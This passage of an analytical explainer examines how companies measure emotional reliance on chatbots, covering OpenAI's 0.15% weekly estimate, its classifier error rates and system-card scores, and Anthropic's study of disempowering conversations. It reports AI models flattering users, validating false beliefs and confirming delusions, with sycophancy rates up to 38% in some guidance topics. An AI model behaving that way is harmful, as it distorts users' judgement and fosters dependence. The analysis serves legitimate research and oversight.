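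| Emotional messages | 23,400 (2%) | 23,400 (2%) |
| Share of emotional messages from the ten heaviest users | 3% | 88% |
| Users who sought support in an average week | About 35 (4%) | About 16 (2%) |

Readers can't tell from either the 33% or the 2% whether those ten people exist. Finding them would require data on individual users, such as the data OpenAI collected on heavy voice users.

The length of the period measured also makes a large difference. In the first population, 33% of users seek support over a year but only about 4% in an average week. OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of weekly users show heightened attachment can't be compared directly with a survey about the past year, both because the periods differ and because seeking support is much more common than being heavily attached.

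An article from the United Nations University calls it a myth that AI is becoming people's therapist and companion. It cites the 1.9% figure and adds that most users treat ChatGPT as a tool rather than a friend. A share of messages doesn't establish this, though it may be true and OpenAI's survey of voice users suggests it. In both invented populations, a third of the users have sought emotional support from the chatbot.

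### The figures compared

In the table, "not published" means that OpenAI has not released the information and press accounts don't supply it. The 7% is nearly half of the 15%.

| Figure | Unit | Period | Population | Definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9% (Chatterji and colleagues) | One random message per conversation | May 2024 to June 2025 | Logged-in adults on personal ChatGPT plans | Personal reflection, or advice on relationships and feelings |
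| 0.4% (Chatterji and colleagues) | One random message per conversation | May 2024 to June 2025 | The same | Games, simulations and role play |
| About 15% (OpenAI, internal) | Conversations | Not published | ChatGPT users, details not published | Seeking life advice |
| About 7% (OpenAI, internal) | Conversations | Not published | ChatGPT users, details not published | Life advice about conflicts or relationships with others |
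| 2.9% (Anthropic, 2025) | Conversations | 6 to 18 April 2025 | Adults on Free and Pro Claude plans | Counselling, coaching, interpersonal advice, companionship, or romantic or sexual roleplay |
| About 6% (Anthropic, 2026) | Conversations, filtered for unique users | Published April 2026 | Claude users | Personal guidance, including health, work, relationships and money |
| 0.15% (OpenAI, 2025) | Users | One week | Active ChatGPT users | Possible signs of heightened emotional attachment |
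| 10% and 4% (surveys cited by Nguyen and colleagues) | People | Recent, cited in 2026 | US adults | Emotional support or advice (10%), companionship (4%) |
| 12% and 16% (surveys cited by Nguyen and colleagues) | People | Recent, cited in 2026 | US teenagers | Emotional support or advice (12%), casual conversation (16%) |

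## OpenAI's weekly estimate of users showing emotional reliance

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to it, and that about 0.03% of all messages contained such signs. The estimate was meant to cover only people who may have become too attached, whereas surveys and topic classifiers count people who seek support from a chatbot, most of whom are probably fine. OpenAI called the analysis initial and warned that the figures might change materially as its methods improved.

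ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15% is about 1.2 million people. TSN's *Искусственный интеллект и его влияние на психическое здоровье*, a Ukrainian news article that relays reporting by Platformer, describes them as users who "develop" a potentially dangerous attachment. That goes further than OpenAI did, because "develop" suggests 1.2 million new cases a week, while the estimate covers everyone who showed the signs that week, including people who had shown them for a year. Heightened attachment also isn't necessarily dangerous.

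OpenAI also estimated that 0.07% of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% had conversations with explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent. Together with the estimate for emotional reliance, these figures add up to almost 3 million people, but some are counted more than once because, according to OpenAI, some users show signs of several risks.

### Healthy engagement and exclusive attachment

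OpenAI's staff classify these conversations using a "taxonomy", a detailed guide to the features of sensitive conversations and to good and bad replies. The taxonomy for emotional reliance distinguishes healthy engagement from concerning patterns. OpenAI gives the example of a user who seems attached only to ChatGPT and whose relationships, well-being or duties suffer as a result.

This example involves both exclusivity and harm to the person. The widower who sees more of his friends since he began talking to a chatbot shows neither. A harder case would be a woman who cares full time for her mother, sees almost nobody else, and talks to ChatGPT most evenings. Her attachment may be close to exclusive, but ChatGPT hasn't replaced anyone. A classifier based only on her messages could easily wrongly attribute her isolation to ChatGPT, when ChatGPT is filling a gap that already existed.

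OpenAI also published a sample exchange to show how ChatGPT should handle emotional reliance. The user says he likes talking to AIs more than to real people, and ChatGPT replies, "I'm here to add to the good things people give you, not replace them." The user states a preference but doesn't mention any harm from it. If OpenAI counts users who send messages like his, the 0.15% includes people whose attachment is milder than the taxonomy's example suggests.

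Outsiders can't check the estimate, because OpenAI has published neither the full taxonomy nor the classifier's instructions. It did publish the prompts for its earlier classifiers of emotional cues. It also left out how many messages it takes for a user to be counted, which weeks and languages the analysis covered, how the results differed by age, and the classifier's precision and recall.

### About five messages per flagged user

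The two percentages give a rough idea of how the flagged messages are spread across users. ChatGPT users averaged about 26 messages a week in July 2025, so 100,000 users would send 2.6 million. If 0.03% of those messages and 0.15% of those users showed heightened attachment, that would be 780 messages and 150 people, or about five messages per person.

If the 780 messages were scattered at random among users, nearly all would come from different people, and about 0.8% of users would have sent at least one. OpenAI's figure for users is 0.15%, only a fifth of that, so either a small group sends such messages repeatedly or OpenAI counts a person only after several. In both cases, one-off remarks like the "I love you" after getting a spreadsheet fixed probably contribute little to OpenAI's figure.

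The clustering is weaker evidence that the people counted are really attached, because a classifier that consistently misclassified a few users' jokes as attachment would produce the same pattern.

### False alarms when the real cases are rare

If a trait is rare enough, most of the people a classifier flags for it can be false positives, even when the classifier is right about almost everyone. OpenAI compares this to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

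Suppose 0.15% of a million users really have heightened attachment, and the classifier correctly flags 80% of them. Its false-positive rate is the share of all other users it wrongly flags.

| Per million users | False-positive rate of 0.1% | False-positive rate of 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Attached users | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Attached users flagged | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Other users flagged | About 1,000 | About 5,000 |
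| Precision | 55% | 19% |
| Share of all users flagged | 0.22% | 0.62% |

In the right-hand column, the classifier correctly classifies 99.5% of unattached users, but four out of five people it flags are still unattached. A company that reported the flagged share as the prevalence of attachment would overstate the prevalence by a factor of four.

An analyst who knows the error rates can correct for them. Specificity is the share of unattached users whom the classifier correctly leaves alone, so it equals 1 minus the false-positive rate. The correction is

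True prevalence = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

With the numbers in the right-hand column, this gives

(0.0062 + 0.995 − 1) / (0.8 + 0.995 − 1) = 0.0012 / 0.795 ≈ 0.15%

But the formula works well only if the specificity is known very accurately. If the analyst assumed it was 99.6% when it was really 99.5%, the estimate would be about 0.28%, nearly double the true figure.

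OpenAI hasn't disclosed whether its 0.15% is the share of users its system flagged or a corrected estimate. If it is the raw share, the false-positive rate can't have been above about 0.15%, because a higher rate would have produced a larger figure through false alarms alone. The real prevalence could still fall anywhere within a wide range.

| False-positive rate | Recall | Real prevalence if 0.15% is the raw flagged share | People, out of 800 million |
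|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 80% | 0.06% | 0.5 million |
| 0.05% | 80% | 0.13% | 1 million |
| 0 | 80% | 0.19% | 1.5 million |
| 0 | 40% | 0.38% | 3 million |

Measuring such a low false-positive rate directly requires checking many users. If reviewers checked 1,000 unattached users and the classifier had flagged none of them, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.3%, twice the whole estimate. To show that it was below 0.03%, they would need to check about 10,000 users and find no false positives.

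It would take much less work for people to read a few hundred flagged cases and see what proportion were real. That proportion estimates the precision, and the true prevalence is the flagged share times precision, divided by recall. Recall would again be hard to estimate, because almost any classifier of this kind would miss a person who has given up her friends for ChatGPT but only discusses recipes with it.

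### From one week to a year

The estimate covers a single week. The share of people affected over a year could be the same or many times higher, depending on whether the same people show signs of emotional reliance each week. The figures below assume a fixed population of 800 million weekly users.

| Who shows the signs each week | Share over a year | People |
|---|---|---|
| The same people all year | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
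| Each person for four weeks in a row, then never again | About 2% | About 16 million |
| Half the same people all year, half new people every week | About 4% | About 32 million |
| Entirely new people every week | 7.8% | About 62 million |

The last row, 52 × 0.15%, is an upper limit that assumes different users every week. That is very unlikely, since someone who is strongly attached to ChatGPT one week will often still be attached the next. The rows above it are all plausible, but they describe different problems. If the same 1.2 million people are attached all year, OpenAI's main concern should be lasting dependence. If 16 million people each rely heavily on ChatGPT for a month, many of them may be going through a divorce or a bereavement, and some may benefit from relying on it.

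A weekly count can also understate how many people are attached at any one time, because someone who depends on ChatGPT all year may write something that reveals it only in some weeks. If every attached user revealed it in one week out of five, a weekly figure of 0.15% would mean that 0.75% of users were attached.

OpenAI could resolve much of this by publishing how many of the accounts flagged in one week are flagged again a month later. Its study of heavy voice users already followed accounts over time without anyone reading the conversations.

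### Better replies are not fewer dependent users

OpenAI published the estimate alongside the results of its 3 October update to GPT-5, the model behind ChatGPT. More than 170 clinicians had worked with OpenAI, writing ideal answers, analyzing replies and rating their safety. The results for emotional reliance look impressive, but they all measure ChatGPT's replies, not users' reliance on it.

| Result | What OpenAI compared | Who or what judged the replies |
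|---|---|---|
| About 80% fewer replies that fell short of the taxonomy | Updated GPT-5 with the August version, in real ChatGPT traffic | Not specified |
| 42% fewer undesired answers | Updated GPT-5 with GPT-4o, on 507 replies in challenging conversations | Clinicians |
| 97% of replies compliant, up from 50% | Updated GPT-5 with the previous version, on more than 1,000 challenging conversations | Automated graders |

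The 80% reduction is the only one of these results that comes from ordinary use. OpenAI gives no starting rate, so unsatisfactory replies may have fallen from 10% to 2% of the relevant conversations, or from 1% to 0.2%.

According to its addendum to the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI built the test around cases in which its existing models were not yet giving ideal replies, so the older model was bound to do poorly. Its 50% score therefore doesn't mean that half of ChatGPT's replies to attached users used to be bad. The addendum lists the scores as 0.507 for the older model and 0.976 for the newer one.

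The clinicians saw a smaller improvement than the automated graders did. Compliance in the automated tests rose from 50% to 97%, so failures fell by about 94%, whereas the clinicians found 42% fewer undesired answers. The clinicians' comparison should have shown the larger improvement, because it was with the older GPT-4o, and OpenAI had already said in August that GPT-5 was meaningfully better than that model at avoiding unhealthy reliance. The gap may exist because the two tests used different conversations, or because clinicians object to replies that satisfy OpenAI's guide. OpenAI used its taxonomies both to teach the model how to reply and to track its performance, so a good score partly shows that the model learned the guide.

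The clinicians also disagreed with one another about whether some replies were desirable. Their agreement ranged from 71% to 77% across the three areas of mental health, suicide and emotional reliance, which OpenAI describes as fair. Some agreement would occur by chance, and how much depends on the share of replies they judged undesirable. If they judged half of the replies undesirable, 74% agreement would correspond to a Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, of 0.48. If they judged only a fifth undesirable, chance alone would produce 68% agreement, and the kappa would be about 0.19.

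The sample exchange shows why experts might differ. ChatGPT tells the user that he deserves connection with others, then asks him what makes talking to it feel easier than talking to people. One psychologist might think this question helps him understand why he avoids people, while another might object that it gives him a reason to continue the conversation.

None of these results shows that fewer people became dependent. If a woman tells ChatGPT every night that nobody else understands her, the old version might answer that it will always be there for her, while the new version might encourage her to call her sister. The new reply is better, but if she doesn't call and comes back the next night, she is as dependent as before.

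The new replies could lower the measured prevalence without making anyone less attached. If ChatGPT mentions a user's sister each time she talks about loneliness, she may stop bringing it up, and a classifier that reads her messages would then stop flagging her. The percentage could also fall because ChatGPT grew. If the same 1.2 million people stayed attached while weekly users rose from 800 million to a billion, the rate would drop from 0.15% to 0.12%.

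### Emotional reliance scores in 2026

OpenAI added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests with GPT-5.1, as it had planned, but by spring 2026 it had changed the test. The October version gave the model a fixed conversation and graded its final reply. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) instead reports results from conversations with a simulated user who reacts to the model's replies and tries to get it to break the rules. The score is the share of all the model's replies that comply with OpenAI's policy. OpenAI writes that models had reached the ceiling of some earlier tests, so those tests could no longer show improvement.

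The new test can detect a model that encourages friendships with other people in its second reply but declares its devotion in its thirtieth. A model can still score high while many of its conversations contain violations. If a model scores 0.953, each conversation has 20 replies, and failures are independent, about 62% of conversations contain at least one violation. In practice, failures probably cluster in certain conversations, which would lower that share.

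The scores in the table come from four documents. The "Thinking" models reason before they answer, while the "Instant" models were ChatGPT's faster defaults. The last column comes from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), which introduced new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna for ChatGPT, so the Sol and Luna versions in that column differ from those in July.

| Model | GPT-5.5 card, April | GPT-5.5 Instant card, May | GPT-5.6 card, July | GPT-5.6 update, August |
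|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 0.857 | | 0.857 | |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.953 | | 0.953 | |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.985 | | 0.985 | |
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 0.981 | | 0.915 | |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | | | 0.976 | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | | | 0.953 | 0.961 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | | | 0.957 | 0.965 |
| GPT-5.1 Instant | | 0.976 | | |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | | 0.992 | | |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | | 0.995 | | 0.987 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | | 0.963 | | 0.965 |
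| GPT-5.5 Instant, May update | | | | 0.988 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | | | | 0.989 |

Newer models don't always score higher. The Thinking models improved a lot between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4, but GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship in July, scored the same as GPT-5.2. The August version of Sol scored lower than the June update of GPT-5.5 Instant, which it replaced as ChatGPT's default model. 3.9% of its replies violated policy, compared with 1.1% for the older model.

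OpenAI considers most of these drops too small to be meaningful. For example, the *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) reports that violations rose from 0.5% for GPT-5.3 Instant to 3.7% for the new model, and that the change was not statistically significant. A few hundred independent replies from each model would normally be enough to establish a sevenfold increase like this one. But replies within one conversation resemble each other, so the test may contain too few separate conversations to detect even a large deterioration. The lack of significance is therefore only weak evidence that the new model is no worse.

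OpenAI's online experiments are more reassuring. In both May and August, OpenAI did not observe an increase in undesirable replies about emotional reliance. It does not give the numbers behind this, and both times it promised to investigate why the online results differed from its offline tests.

The change in GPT-5.5's score is harder to explain. It fell from 0.981 in April to 0.915 in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) in July, so the share of replies that violated policy rose from 1.9% to 8.5%. The scores of the three older Thinking models were identical in both cards. OpenAI cautions that it compares recent snapshots of earlier models and that values "may vary slightly", but this change is more than slight. OpenAI gives no specific cause. An update may have made GPT-5.5 worse, or OpenAI may have changed the test and carried over the old scores for the other three models. GPT-5.6 Sol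 scored clearly higher than GPT-5.5 did in the July card, but lower than GPT-5.5 did in April.

### Voice models and teenagers

OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) compares GPT-Live-1 with the older model behind Advanced Voice Mode on two sets of difficult spoken prompts, and the change in the emotional reliance score depends on the set. On prompts from users who had agreed to share their recordings, the score fell from 0.88 to 0.82, a change that was not statistically significant. On artificial prompts that OpenAI generated from its safety policies, it rose from 0.72 to 0.91.

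OpenAI explains that the real prompts often have more ambiguous context, longer histories and users who keep steering the model towards unsafe replies, and that failures on them can be subtler and less severe. On these prompts, GPT-Live-1 scored lowest on emotional reliance and between 0.90 and 0.97 on the other five categories. This fits the idea that reliance is harder to handle than, say, a request for illegal goods, because no single message has to be objectionable. It also suggests that good scores with simulated users may not fully carry over to real ones.

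In August 2026, OpenAI began publishing separate tests for users under 18, for whom its rules are stricter. For example, ChatGPT should not engage in romantic roleplay with them or present itself as a substitute for real relationships. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.921 for emotional reliance under these rules, compared with 0.937 for the model it replaced, a difference OpenAI found was not statistically significant. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, reports that Astra improved on Sol in this category and performed on par or better across all its safety evaluations.

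These tests show whether ChatGPT follows stricter rules with teenagers, but OpenAI has not published an equivalent of the 0.15% estimate for teenage users. If teenagers made up 5% of all users and 1% of those teenagers were heavily attached, the attached teenagers would account for a third of the 0.15%.

### No newer count of users

OpenAI does not appear to have updated its 0.15% estimate since October 2025. The emotional reliance results in its 2026 system cards are scores for replies in deliberately difficult conversations, and OpenAI repeatedly warns that the error rates don't represent average traffic.

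The July card does include one set of estimates for ordinary traffic. OpenAI took past GPT-5.5 conversations from users who let it use their data to improve its models, had GPT-5.6 Sol write a new final reply to each, and labelled the results automatically. It forecast that replies violating its mental health policy would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. These figures are the share of replies in which ChatGPT breaks a rule about mental health, while the October figure, also 0.03%, is the share of messages that suggest attachment, so the July estimates do not update it.

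This method also can't show how a new model affects the people who use it, because every conversation up to the final reply took place with GPT-5.5. If GPT-5.6 Sol led people to confide in it every night, the old conversations wouldn't show that change.

OpenAI seems able to produce a new estimate, since it writes in the GPT-Live card that its monitoring systems for text and voice allow it to measure prevalence. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, has called on the company to publish figures over time so people can see whether the problem is getting better or worse. A single estimate can't show whether the October update helped, because there is no published figure from before it.

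In *GPT 5.5*, a review of that model's system card, the writer thezvi objects that the reply scores measure only whether the model violated a policy. He cares most about whether the reply helps or harms the user. The objection is fair, because if a man with no friends tells ChatGPT that it is all he has, "You should talk to a friend" would probably comply with the policy and do him no good. The clinicians' review in October came closer to what thezvi wants because it relied on professional judgement, but the clinicians rated replies and did not follow what happened to the users.

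OpenAI has warned that future measurements may not be directly comparable with past ones because its tools keep changing. This makes it harder to publish a series of estimates, but whenever OpenAI changes the classifier, it could run the old and new versions on the same week of conversations and publish both results. If the old version gave 0.15% and the new one 0.25%, readers would know that the difference came from the classifier and could compare later figures with the 0.25%.

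## Anthropic's study of conversations that may weaken users' judgement

In its June 2025 study, Anthropic sorted Claude conversations by what people wanted, such as coaching or companionship. These categories don't show whether a conversation did the user any good. A man's conversation about his marriage counts as interpersonal advice whether Claude helps him work out what to say to his wife or declares her a narcissist. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) instead analyzed about 1.5 million Claude conversations for how severely they might distort a person's beliefs, values or actions. Two of the paper's four authors were at Anthropic when they wrote it.

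### Beliefs, values and actions

Sharma and colleagues call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements don't reflect their own values, or their actions don't fit those values. The researchers can seldom tell from a transcript what someone truly values, so they mostly rate the potential for disempowerment, meaning whether a conversation could have one of these effects. They compare this to a doctor's position. A doctor controls a patient's prescriptions and shapes how the patient understands the illness, and so could easily disempower the patient, though a good doctor doesn't.

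A classifier rates each of the three kinds of potential as none, mild, moderate or severe.

| Potential for | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | Claude flatters the user or lets small errors pass | Claude validates questionable beliefs | Claude confirms delusions or makes up information |
| Value judgement distortion | The user occasionally asks for Claude's opinion on values | Claude becomes the judge of right and wrong | The user systematically hands moral judgement to Claude |
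| Action distortion | The user wants input on minor decisions | The user regularly delegates significant decisions | The user delegates many decisions across different parts of life |

The rating also depends on the stakes, how confident Claude sounds and whether the user pushes back. One overconfident reply about a medical condition can be enough for a moderate rating.

None of the three is a measure of dependence. Claude could badly mislead a man who asks it one question about his health and never returns, and the widower from the earlier example could talk to it every night without being misled.

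### Attachment, reliance and vulnerability

The study also rates four "amplifying factors", which are closer to dependence, on the same four levels. The researchers didn't count these as disempowerment but expected them to make it more likely. One is authority projection, in which the user explicitly places Claude's judgement above their own, rather than just asking for advice repeatedly.

Attachment is an emotional bond with Claude as a friend, companion or partner. It is mild if someone looks forward to chatting with Claude, moderate if they start to prefer Claude to their friends for emotional support, and severe if their identity or self-worth depends on it. Sincere declarations of love also count as severe, as do elaborate systems for preserving the same AI partner between chats. The classifier is instructed to consider the user's stance towards Claude and not the topic, so describing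 a trauma doesn't count as attachment on its own.

Reliance and dependency is about whether the person can function without Claude. This is close to what other studies call emotional dependence, but it also covers practical matters. A mild case might be a medical student who feels odd revising alone, and a severe case might be someone who can't choose lunch without asking Claude. Long conversations and frequent use are not evidence of dependency under the instructions, which suggest asking what happens when the AI is unavailable.

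That is a much better question than how often someone uses Claude, but the classifier works from a single transcript. Several examples in the instructions describe habits that lasted months, which the classifier can detect only if the user mentions them.

The moderate level also includes people whose reliance may be healthy. In one example, an anxious person talks to the AI three or four times a week. When it is unavailable, they cope by texting a partner or doing breathing exercises, though this takes longer. The severe ratings are therefore the better guide to dependence.

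Vulnerability describes the user's circumstances, regardless of their relationship with Claude. Someone who is heartbroken but still seeing friends is mildly vulnerable, and someone in an acute crisis is severely vulnerable. A person in crisis who asks Claude for a helpline number and then calls it would be rated "severe" for vulnerability but "none" for reliance.

### Screening and validation

The researchers took a random sample of 1,499,397 conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed those of little relevance, such as purely technical ones. It also removed conversations in which the user had malicious aims, because the researchers don't think Claude should empower people to pursue them. This left 110,233 conversations, or 7.35% of the sample, which the larger Claude Opus 4.5 rated on all seven scales. Clio then grouped descriptions of these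 conversations.

To test the screening, the team ran the full classifiers on 5,000 conversations that users had shared through Claude's feedback buttons. The screening would have discarded about 12% of the conversations that the full classifiers rated moderate or severe on any scale.

The test of the ratings themselves was much smaller. One person rated 50 conversations on the seven scales, for a total of 350 ratings. Claude Opus 4.5 gave the same rating in 74% of cases and came within one level in 96%. Coming within one level is a weak test because there are only four levels. If the human ratings had been spread evenly across them, a program that always answered "mild" would have been within one level 75% of the time. A one-level error can also turn a moderate case into a severe one, or the reverse, which matters a great deal when a study reports how rare severe cases are.

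The team included many severe cases among the 50 conversations because a random sample would have contained almost none. This left too few ordinary conversations to estimate the classifier's false-positive rate. The classifier rated about 0.04% of all conversations severe for reliance, so a false-positive rate of only 0.02% would account for half of those ratings.

The results contain some errors. The instructions exclude users who make Claude call them "master" from authority projection, but this was the second most common pattern among the 539 conversations rated moderate or severe on that scale. One group of conversations rated moderate for vulnerability consisted of roleplay about fictional characters in crisis, and it was unclear what those stories meant to the users.

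### How common the severe cases were

Anthropic's summary of the paper gives approximate rates for every level.

| | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion potential | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgement distortion potential | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion potential | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |
| Vulnerability | 1 in 40 | 1 in 55 | 1 in 330 |
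| Attachment | 1 in 150 | 1 in 450 to 500 | 1 in 1,200 |
| Reliance and dependency | 1 in 150 | 1 in 450 to 500 | 1 in 2,500 |
| Authority projection | 1 in 175 | 1 in 8,500 | 1 in 3,900 |

That is about 1,250 conversations with severe attachment and 600 with severe reliance in the sample. The rate for severe attachment, about 0.08%, is between OpenAI's estimates of 0.03% of messages and 0.15% of weekly users. But the units and definitions differ, so the figures only weakly support each other.

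Sharma and colleagues convert their rates into daily counts by assuming a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day. For severe reality distortion potential, the calculation is

100,000,000 × 0.076% = 76,000 conversations a day

At the same volume, about 40,000 conversations a day would involve severe reliance. If each person involved had four of these conversations a day, that would be only 10,000 people.

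The 100 million figure is an assumption, not Claude's actual volume. The paper defends it as conservative by pointing to ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, but ChatGPT's rates could be quite different. About 40% of the Claude conversations involved software development, and fewer than 1% of those had moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions, compared with about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle. A chatbot that people used more for their private lives would probably have a higher overall rate, even if it gave the same replies as Claude.

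In the grouped descriptions, the user's human support seemed to have collapsed in about a quarter of the conversations rated moderate or severe for reliance, but most users in those conversations still had some. Among attached users, Claude's most common role was substitute therapist, and romantic partner was also common. Most were attached to Claude itself rather than to a character they had invented.

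These shares are rough because a model estimated them from descriptions of groups of conversations. For example, it may count all 60 conversations in a group described as coming from people with nobody else to turn to, even if a few of those people have close families.

All four amplifying factors tended to accompany higher rates of disempowerment potential. This supports the idea that attached or vulnerable people are at greater risk of being misled. But the same model rated both the factors and the disempowerment potential from the same transcript, so a misreading could affect both ratings. For example, if the model mistakes a novelist's draft for a diary, it may wrongly record both a vulnerable person and a delusion.

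### Signs that distortion occurred

When a conversation had moderate or severe potential, Claude Opus 4.5 also checked for signs that the distortion had taken place, which the paper calls "actualized" disempowerment. For beliefs, it looked for signs that a user had adopted a false belief or acted on it, for example by ending a relationship over a conspiracy theory that Claude had endorsed. For actions and value judgements, it looked mainly for regret or resentment. Some users sent a message that Claude had drafted, then came back and wrote "it wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their intuition.

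The classifier found signs of actual reality distortion in about 720 conversations (0.048% of the total) and of actual action distortion in about 270 (0.018%). It found none for value judgements. The 720 are about 10% of the conversations with moderate or severe potential for reality distortion, while the 270 are about 2% of those with the same levels of potential for action distortion. This may be because people keep talking about what they believe, whereas someone who sends a message Claude wrote may never mention how it turned out.

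Sharma and colleagues consider these figures likely lower bounds, since people may not notice that they have been misled, or may not return to say so. That is plausible if the classifier makes few false alarms, but the team tested it on only a handful of positive examples. If it wrongly flagged 1% of the roughly 13,000 conversations it screened for action distortion, about half of the 270 it flagged would be errors.

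The signs are also ambiguous. A man who asks someone out with a message Claude wrote and gets turned down may regret sending it only because it failed, even though it said exactly what he meant. A woman who believes that her former partner is following her may be right. Claude would be wrong to tell her this was 100% certain, but a transcript can't establish that her belief is false.

### What a thumbs-up measures

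The researchers also ran their classifiers on more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential more often than average, for all three kinds of distortion.

When the conversation contained signs that the distortion had occurred, approval was below average for distorted actions and value judgements, but still above average for distorted beliefs. The low approval for actions is partly a result of the method, because regret is one of the signs used to identify these cases, and people who regret a message are unlikely to praise the chatbot that wrote it. The figure for value judgements is even less reliable, because the team never found a real example on which to test that classifier.

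The result for beliefs is more informative. Suppose a woman asks Claude whether her husband's late-night texts prove an affair, Claude says they do, and she feels vindicated and clicks thumbs-up. Her rating stays the same even if she later learns that he was texting his sister about their father's illness. If she never finds out, she will keep thinking the advice was good.

A developer that measured well-being by user approval would count this conversation as a success. Approval could mislead in the same way when people seek emotional support, because a person who is becoming dependent on a chatbot may be grateful for every reply.

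Users may have liked Claude's warmth, and they had no chance to compare its reply with one that was equally warm but more careful, so the finding doesn't show that people like being misled. The average rating is also easy to exceed if many ratings are complaints about broken code. But Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern within each subject area, so these complaints can't fully explain it.

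Approval matters because developers use people's preferences to train chatbots, often through a preference model, a program trained to predict which replies people would favour. The researchers tested one of Anthropic's on 360 artificial prompts designed to elicit disempowering replies from Claude. Claude Sonnet 4.5 generated 32 replies to each prompt, and the researchers used the preference model to select the highest-scoring reply from larger and larger sets of them. The share of disempowering replies among those selected hardly rose or fell as the sets grew, although it should have fallen if the model scored such replies lower.

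This result is less worrying than the users' ratings, which gave reason to expect a preference for disempowering replies. But it suggests that training Claude to satisfy such a model would do little to reduce the problem. The program that judged the replies was inconsistent, so the test could have missed a modest effect.

### The increase during 2025

Anthropic keeps feedback conversations longer than ordinary ones, so the team could also use them to study changes over time. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp increase around June 2025. Amplifying factors, especially vulnerability, also became more common. The researchers used the same classifiers for every month, so the rise can't be explained by a change in classifiers.

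Disempowerment potential became more common partly because more of the conversations were about high-risk subjects, but it also became more common within those subjects.

Recorded vulnerability may have risen because different people were giving feedback, or because the same people had grown more willing to tell Claude about their troubles. Sharma and colleagues doubt that people's lives simply became harder over the year. A user who first mentions her depression in August may have been just as depressed in January, but the classifier would record a rise in vulnerability.

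A change in which conversations people rate could produce the same trend, even if the number of concerning conversations stayed constant. Suppose people rate 10,000 conversations in a month, of which 300 are concerning and 5,000 are complaints about mistakes. If a better model halves the complaints the next year and nothing else changes, the concerning share rises from 3% (300 of 10,000) to 4% (300 of 7,500).

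Changes in Claude may also have contributed to the rise, which roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. But the rise continued over several months, and an effect of the models alone should have appeared more abruptly. Anthropic also writes that sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree with users, has declined from one generation of Claude to the next. Because sycophantic validation was the most common mechanism of reality distortion potential, this decline is some evidence against the models being the cause.

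The trend is therefore weak evidence that Claude's users in general are at greater risk than before. A better test would be to repeat the December 2025 analysis on a random sample from a later month, because that sample would not depend on who clicks the feedback buttons.

### Personal guidance in 2026

Anthropic's April 2026 study of personal guidance looked more closely at sycophancy, one of the ways conversations may weaken users' judgement. Anthropic found that Claude was sycophantic in 9% of conversations in which people sought guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The rate was 18% when users pushed back, compared with 9% when they didn't.

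This complicates the severity ratings, in which pushback usually counts as a sign that the user is thinking independently. A man who only wants validation may reject Claude's suggestion that his wife has a point, and keep pushing back until Claude agrees with him. The instructions for reality distortion include a warning that pushback isn't always protective, so the classifier may catch some of these cases.

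Anthropic used such patterns to create training examples for newer models. It then tested the models by having them continue real conversations in which earlier versions of Claude had been sycophantic. In relationship guidance, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6, though Anthropic can't say how much of the drop was due to the new training. The same test could also help explain the rise in 2025. If models from before and after that June continued the same conversations, a change in users could not explain any difference in their replies.

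Anthropic kept only one conversation per user in the guidance study, so it could not follow people over time. It acknowledges that transcripts don't show whether Claude changed anyone's mind or what people did afterwards. In 22% of cases, people mentioned other sources of support, such as friends or professionals. The rest may have had support without mentioning it. Anthropic proposes interviewing people after they receive guidance.

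The outside researchers who used Clio in 2026 also worked from samples of conversations. According to Captain Compliance's *Inside 750,000 Claude Conversations*, groups at Stanford, Oxford and the evaluation organization METR each received findings from about 250,000 conversations. Benzinga's *Anthropic’s Claude Study Reveals Surprising Shift in How Humans Work With AI* (2026) gives 250,000 as the total, and reports that people delegated consequential tasks in more than half of the conversations. This is compatible with severe action distortion potential in only 1 conversation in 6,000, because a task can be consequential without involving anyone's personal values, as when a company asks Claude to fix its payroll software.

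Anthropic's survey of Claude users from March to September 2026 followed individuals but did not measure emotional dependence. Anthropic says that studying users over time in its disempowerment research could help it build safeguards that respond to sustained patterns, since its current ones mostly assess single exchanges. For example, a man who asks Claude every evening whether his wife still loves him might never write a message that looks alarming by itself.

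## Independent checks on transcripts donated by users

Outside researchers have no access to OpenAI's or Anthropic's records, but they can ask users to share their conversations and answer questions about their friends, mood or loneliness. This method, called data donation, lets researchers read the text, check the labels, and compare them with the donors' answers. The samples contain hundreds of people rather than millions, and include only those who agreed to let researchers read their chats.

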